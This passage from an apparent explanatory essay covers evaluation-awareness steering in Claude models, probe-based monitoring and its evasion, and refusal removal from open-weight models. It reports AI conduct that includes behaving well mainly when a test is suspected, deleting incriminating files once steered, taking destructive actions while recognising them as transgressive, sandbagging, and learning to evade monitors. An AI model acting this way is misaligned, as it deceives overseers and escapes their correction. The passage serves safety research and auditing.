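On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test much less often, but for most vectors it raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5%, or not at all. Steering with ten random latents of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for the largest effects. This control is less informative about the vectors from contrasting prompts, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. The increase on research sabotage is also weak evidence, because it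 came from one or a few trials out of 50.

In one case, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it deleted them. Unspoken recognition that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for misaligned behaviour in these tests, so the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

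Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might represent both being tested and behaving well. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for recognising a test and the second for ethical caution, and the model starts at (4, 3). If the researchers steer by −5 along (0.8, 0.6), they get (0, 0). This removes the caution along with the recognition of the test, so the model's behaviour would not show what it does in ordinary use. The contrasting prompts never mentioned good or bad conduct, which makes such a mixed vector less likely but doesn't rule it out.

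The researchers also checked whether the latents predicted the model's behaviour without steering. They collected ten responses to each honeypot from the early snapshot, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four latents that had risen in training predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. These latents probably influence normal behaviour somewhat, but they explain little of the variation.

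Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests and partly on real improvement. It adds that deception isn't needed to explain the result, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In every steering experiment, the final model behaved about as well as earlier Claude models or better.

Later Claude models gave similar results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the same kind of steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. The model may be easier to misuse in real conditions, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also run this check with real users. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, steering had similar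 effects on that model and little effect on deception or power-seeking.

The problem persists. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

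### An audit of 53 traits

Outsiders can run such checks on open-weight models. Zeng and colleagues did so in July 2026, using persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The table groups the traits as natural (strong by default), steerable (strengthened by steering) or intractable (neither).

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen: natural / steerable / intractable | GPT-OSS: natural / steerable / intractable |
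|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Elementary school teacher | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent carrying out tasks | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

By default, both models were patient, gentle and respectful as teachers. As clinicians, they showed empathy, trustworthiness, emotional containment and humility about what they knew. They also noticed strains in the relationship with a patient and took responsibility for repairing them. All nine agent traits, including resourceful, ethical, autonomous and opportunistic, were natural.

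Steering most affected exaggerated or undesirable styles. In Qwen, the five traits that increased most were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (becoming too emotionally involved with a patient). In GPT-OSS, they were hyperbole, playfulness, excessive validation, sycophancy and a tendency to interpret what patients say.

The two models differed most on general personality. GPT-OSS had more natural traits than Qwen, but several traits that were easy to strengthen in Qwen were hard to strengthen in GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS refused to write examples of "evil," so the method didn't work for that trait, but the model may still represent it.

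Zeng and colleagues compared the clinician results with the judgement of a board-certified psychologist who had not seen them. The psychologist rated seven of the 17 traits desirable and ten undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, all of which the psychologist rated desirable. The results matched the psychologist's ratings on every trait except an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation but the models showed only weakly by default.

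Chance is a poor explanation for this. If the six natural traits were drawn at random from the 17, the probability that all six would be among the seven desirable ones is about 1 in 1,770. But the result depends on one psychologist, and GPT-OSS judged the responses of both models, including its own. Zeng and colleagues checked its judgments against another judge's on only three traits.

The match also reflects the models' behaviour more than their activations, since a trait counts as natural mainly because of how the model answers without steering. Zeng and colleagues got the same label as the full audit for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in GPT-OSS by using ordinary answers to 20 to 40 questions, together with whether the model refused to produce examples of the trait. The full audit takes around ten hours per trait on one graphics processor, or more than 500 hours for 53 traits. An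 auditor who only wants to know a model's default character could therefore read its answers and skip most of the steering.

Steering also lets an auditor measure how easily an undesirable trait grows. Zeng and colleagues also combined the 19 general traits in Qwen, two at a time. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone. All 40 pairs consisted of two steerable traits and none included a natural trait, which suggests that default traits are more robust.

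It isn't clear how well these measurements predict what users or further training could bring out. The study had no random-vector control, so some of the growth may not be specific to the traits. Changing the required gain from 10 points to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model. The paper describes the labels as coarse and recommends against relying on persona steering in settings such as therapy without expert review.

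### Why a silent probe is weak evidence of safety

In the earlier example, only five of the 989,906 responses that the probe doesn't flag are bad, so an unflagged response looks very safe. But this assumes that the probe catches 95% of bad responses, and an auditor usually knows that figure only for the kinds of response used to test the probe. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% and varies the share of bad responses caught.

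| Share of bad responses caught | Chance that an unflagged response is bad |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 198,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 19,800 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the probe flags good and bad responses equally often, so a response it doesn't flag is just as likely to be bad as it was before the check.

Probes can come close to that last row without outward signs of failure. The simple Gemini probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of attacks in very long prompts. One deception probe did barely better than guessing on lies that models had learned in training, and a factuality direction reversed during some conversations. A low score can therefore mean different things in different contexts. The model may also change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that developers keep updating deployed models while a probe trained on the original version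 stays the same.

A probe also covers only a concept that someone thought to look for. The 53 traits in the persona audit, for example, do not include deliberately doing badly on a test, so a model could have that habit and still pass. An SAE reduces this problem because it can find concepts that nobody chose in advance. Anthropic might not have thought to train a probe for discussions of AI safety, for instance. But someone still has to notice the important latent among many others and interpret it correctly.

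A probe can also become less reliable when a developer trains against it. If a model is penalised whenever a deception probe gives a high score, it can lower the score by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way that the probe doesn't detect. An auditor can't tell from the score which has happened. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models can learn to evade some monitors of this kind during fine-tuning, and the penalty on misalignment latents described earlier also soon stopped working. An auditor should therefore keep some probes out of training and give little weight to a good score on any probe that the developer trained against.

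### What probes add to other checks

These objections aren't a reason to stop using probes, because other checks also fail, often for different reasons. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch only what the model writes down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of Anthropic's tests and adds that many of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A probe doesn't depend on written reasoning or on another model's evaluation.

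Activations can also help explain behaviour that an auditor has already seen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. This affects how to fix the problem, because teaching a model the rules won't help much if it already represents them and breaks them anyway.

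Reading activations takes little compute, so developers can screen more transcripts than people could practically read. *Section 4b*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and used latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to flag some for review. False alarms do less harm here, because a flagged transcript only gets a closer reading.

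Other checks that take little compute can match or outperform a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations about as well as probes or better in every model tested above 410 million parameters. Steering failed to correct the hallucinations in all seven models. The probe's main advantage was that it could give a warning before the model wrote anything, which could be useful for medical or legal questions. The paper recommends combining probes with measures of confidence.

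Anthropic now uses activation analysis as one check among several. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes analysis of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the rest of the alignment assessment, alongside a check for deliberate underperformance. For Mythos 5.2, the company also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and testing by outside organisations, according to Help Net Security.

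## What do these directions mean for the safeguards of open-weight models?

When a model's weights are public, people can largely undo its refusal training at little cost and without making the model much less capable. Refusals therefore cannot be the only safeguard on an open-weight model. Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the open chat models of the time were defenceless against this, and hoped their work would inform decisions about which models to release. Most attempts to make refusals harder to remove have since failed independent tests. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, but only for some kinds of harm.

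### Willingness and knowledge

Refusal training mainly affects whether a model complies with a request. The knowledge the model gained in pretraining stays in the weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which editing refusal out of a model's weights, commonly called abliteration, raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%. The model's ability hardly improved, with its score on security tasks rising only from 0.46 to 0.50. How dangerous an altered model is therefore depends mostly on what it learned in pretraining.

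A company that hosts a model can add other safeguards, such as filtering requests and replies, looking for suspicious accounts, fixing a flaw for every user at once, or withdrawing the model. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave all of these out. They can also leave out probes and activation capping, which are extra steps that whoever runs the model has to add.

Users of a hosted model normally see only its text, so they cannot change its activations or weights. The main concern is that a thief or an insider might copy the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and notes that some developers have made no public commitments on security. Stolen weights could be more dangerous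 than published ones, because closed models are more capable on average and nobody would have prepared them for release.

### How much does the finding add to the risk?

The marginal risk of a release or a publication is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a blog post that preceded their paper, Arditi and colleagues argued that the marginal risk of their work was negligible because people already knew that cheap fine-tuning could remove refusals, and because the developers of all the models in the study had also published base versions without safety training.

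The first reason is convincing for skilled attackers, who already had a method that worked. The second is weaker, because turning a base model into a useful assistant takes further work. Neither applies to people who lacked the skill or patience for fine-tuning. Each simplification makes removing refusal practical for more of them, and the technique did spread. In a later comment on the post, one of the paper's supervisors counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each.

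Those downloads also show why the difficulty of removing refusals matters less once someone shares an altered model. Even if only a hundred people in the world could alter a particular model, a single upload would give a version without refusals to anyone who can download and run it. Fine-tuning alone could have produced such uploads, so the simpler technique probably changed how many altered models exist and how soon they appear, not whether they exist.

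Download counts don't measure misuse, because many users may want a model that writes violent fiction or one that doesn't refuse harmless questions. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what altered models will do. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, gave 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 replies. Two of the models were publicly available versions that third parties had stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

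Across the whole set, ordinary models fully refused only 57% of the time. Compliance was 17% when the prompt stated an intention to cause harm and 42% when it gave research as the reason. The researchers made only one attempt per request, so a persistent user would probably have got more. With an altered model, a user still doesn't need to invent a reason or try again, and if the model runs on private hardware, no company can see the conversation or close the account.

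Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of the models' replies gave real assistance beyond what equivalent web searches found. It ran the searches to test the common objection that a search engine would supply the same information. Hadley adds that a model can encourage someone and correct their mistakes over a long exchange, which a web page cannot do. He directs the benchmark, and this pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

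There is much less evidence that altered models have caused actual harm. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, but that count covers AI tools in general. It doesn't show how many of the plotters used a model without refusals, or whether they would have failed without one.

Judging each release separately can also underestimate the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can accumulate even if each one seems acceptable. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by about 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. The 2024 finding probably helped skilled attackers little and everyone else more. Its effect grows as the models people apply it to become more capable.

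### Making refusals harder to remove

If one direction controls refusal, one defence is to make refusal depend on more than that direction. Young reviews three attempts. The first trains the model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is suppressed, which reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. The second spreads the refusal signal across more tokens. Attempts to remove refusal then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. The third removes the direction at random during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals, which reduced attack success by about 95%.

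These results show that developers can protect refusals against the removal of a particular direction. But an attacker with the weights can choose another method. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including one trained to withstand suppression of its refusal direction.

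Hossain and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that were compliant, specific and convincing. They counted tampering as successful only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on a general exam. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%. Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Smaller experiments with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

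Tamper-resistant training, in which developers simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them, showed the strongest signs of resistance. One such defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. However, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the exam before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from not following the answer format. A developer would be unlikely to accept this drop in performance for such a small gain in safety.

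Defences did better against weak attacks. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, a mild form of harmful retraining raised Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score only to 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Against full-strength retraining, none of the defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82. Protection against mild retraining may still be useful, because refusals can also weaken by accident when someone retrains a model for a harmless purpose.

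Developers tend to test their defences against the attack they had in mind, which is part of the problem. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that many developers also assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful, although it has already learned a great deal of harmful material in pretraining. Simple attacks that involved no retraining raised the success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

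Young compared older and newer models in November 2026 and found that the newer ones were not always harder to alter.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A model cannot provide information it never learned, even if it does not refuse the request. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They measured the effect with questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge.

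The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. One version removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data. Another used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

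The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining could withstand. This makes sense, because a small change can make a model willing to answer again, but a model that lacks the knowledge has to be taught the subject. An attacker also needs good material to teach it from. O'Brien and colleagues note that the questions and documents used in such research cost over $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain.

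But 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more, so the protection depends largely on how hard the material is to find. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful material. This made the models much worse at using the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

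Filtering is also better suited to removing dangerous knowledge than to preventing harmful behaviour. Technical knowledge about pathogens appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of it, but toxic language and a willingness to help with harmful requests do not depend on rare facts. In two earlier studies, models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand such behaviour to avoid it. If so, filtering cannot make a model refuse requests such as writing a fraudulent email.

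Filtering has withstood more retraining than any other defence described here, but the independent test by Hossain and colleagues did not include it, because they studied only defences that rely on refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, but that figure comes from *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not separate confirmation.

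### Using the same knowledge to reduce over-refusal

Developers can also use refusal directions to stop models from refusing harmless requests. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when a user adds an emotional statement before an otherwise unchanged request, which may lead the model to offer reassurance without doing the task. They found that such statements moved the activations of harmless requests towards refusal in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

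Researchers estimated the average shift in a small group of SAE latents related to refusal, then steered the model by the same amount in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Request and intervention | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No emotional statement | 17.2% | 0% |
| Emotional statement | 21.4% | 0% |
| Emotional statement, shift reversed along the single refusal direction | 21.4% | 6.2% |
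| Emotional statement, steering along a random direction | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Emotional statement, shift reversed in the group of latents | 18.8% | 0% |

Reversing the shift in the group of latents undid more than half of the extra refusals without making the model answer harmful requests. The single direction did worse on both measures. The gain was small, at 2.6 percentage points, and most of the model's refusals of harmless requests were unrelated to emotion. Stronger steering reduced refusals further but also made the model answer more harmful requests.

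Better-calibrated refusals could also make altered models less attractive to anyone who downloads them because the original refuses harmless questions. This would not affect people who want help with something harmful.

### Openness and irreversible release

Publishing weights lets outsiders study models and adapt them to their needs. Arditi and colleagues could find their refusal directions, and others could check the result, because the models' weights were public. Independent researchers can also use public weights to find flaws that a developer missed or did not report. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most universities, small companies and governments can study or adapt one only if someone else releases it. With the weights, they can adapt a model to a minority language, or use it on medical records on their own computers instead of sending the records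 to a company abroad. Hadley, despite his warnings, calls open models one of the most valuable developments in the field.

The best argument for withholding a model's weights is that a release cannot be reversed. A hosting site can delete a model, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already made. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer cannot correct every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because one country's release becomes available everywhere.

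Both cases depend on how capable the model is. Removing refusals from a model too weak to give dangerous help does little harm, and the benefits of openness may easily outweigh the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so fewer new releases will be that weak. Hadley cites a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026. On average, the hosted version completed 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so it had little refusal left to remove in that area.

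A developer should therefore judge an open-weight release by what the model can do without its refusals. OpenAI did something close to this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. It retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. Hadley wants every developer of a leading open model to try removing the model's safeguards and publish the results, and says he knows of no major release that has come with such a test. He argues that the developer should restrict or cancel the release if the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with auditors and small groups of users, to look for serious problems before making the weights public.
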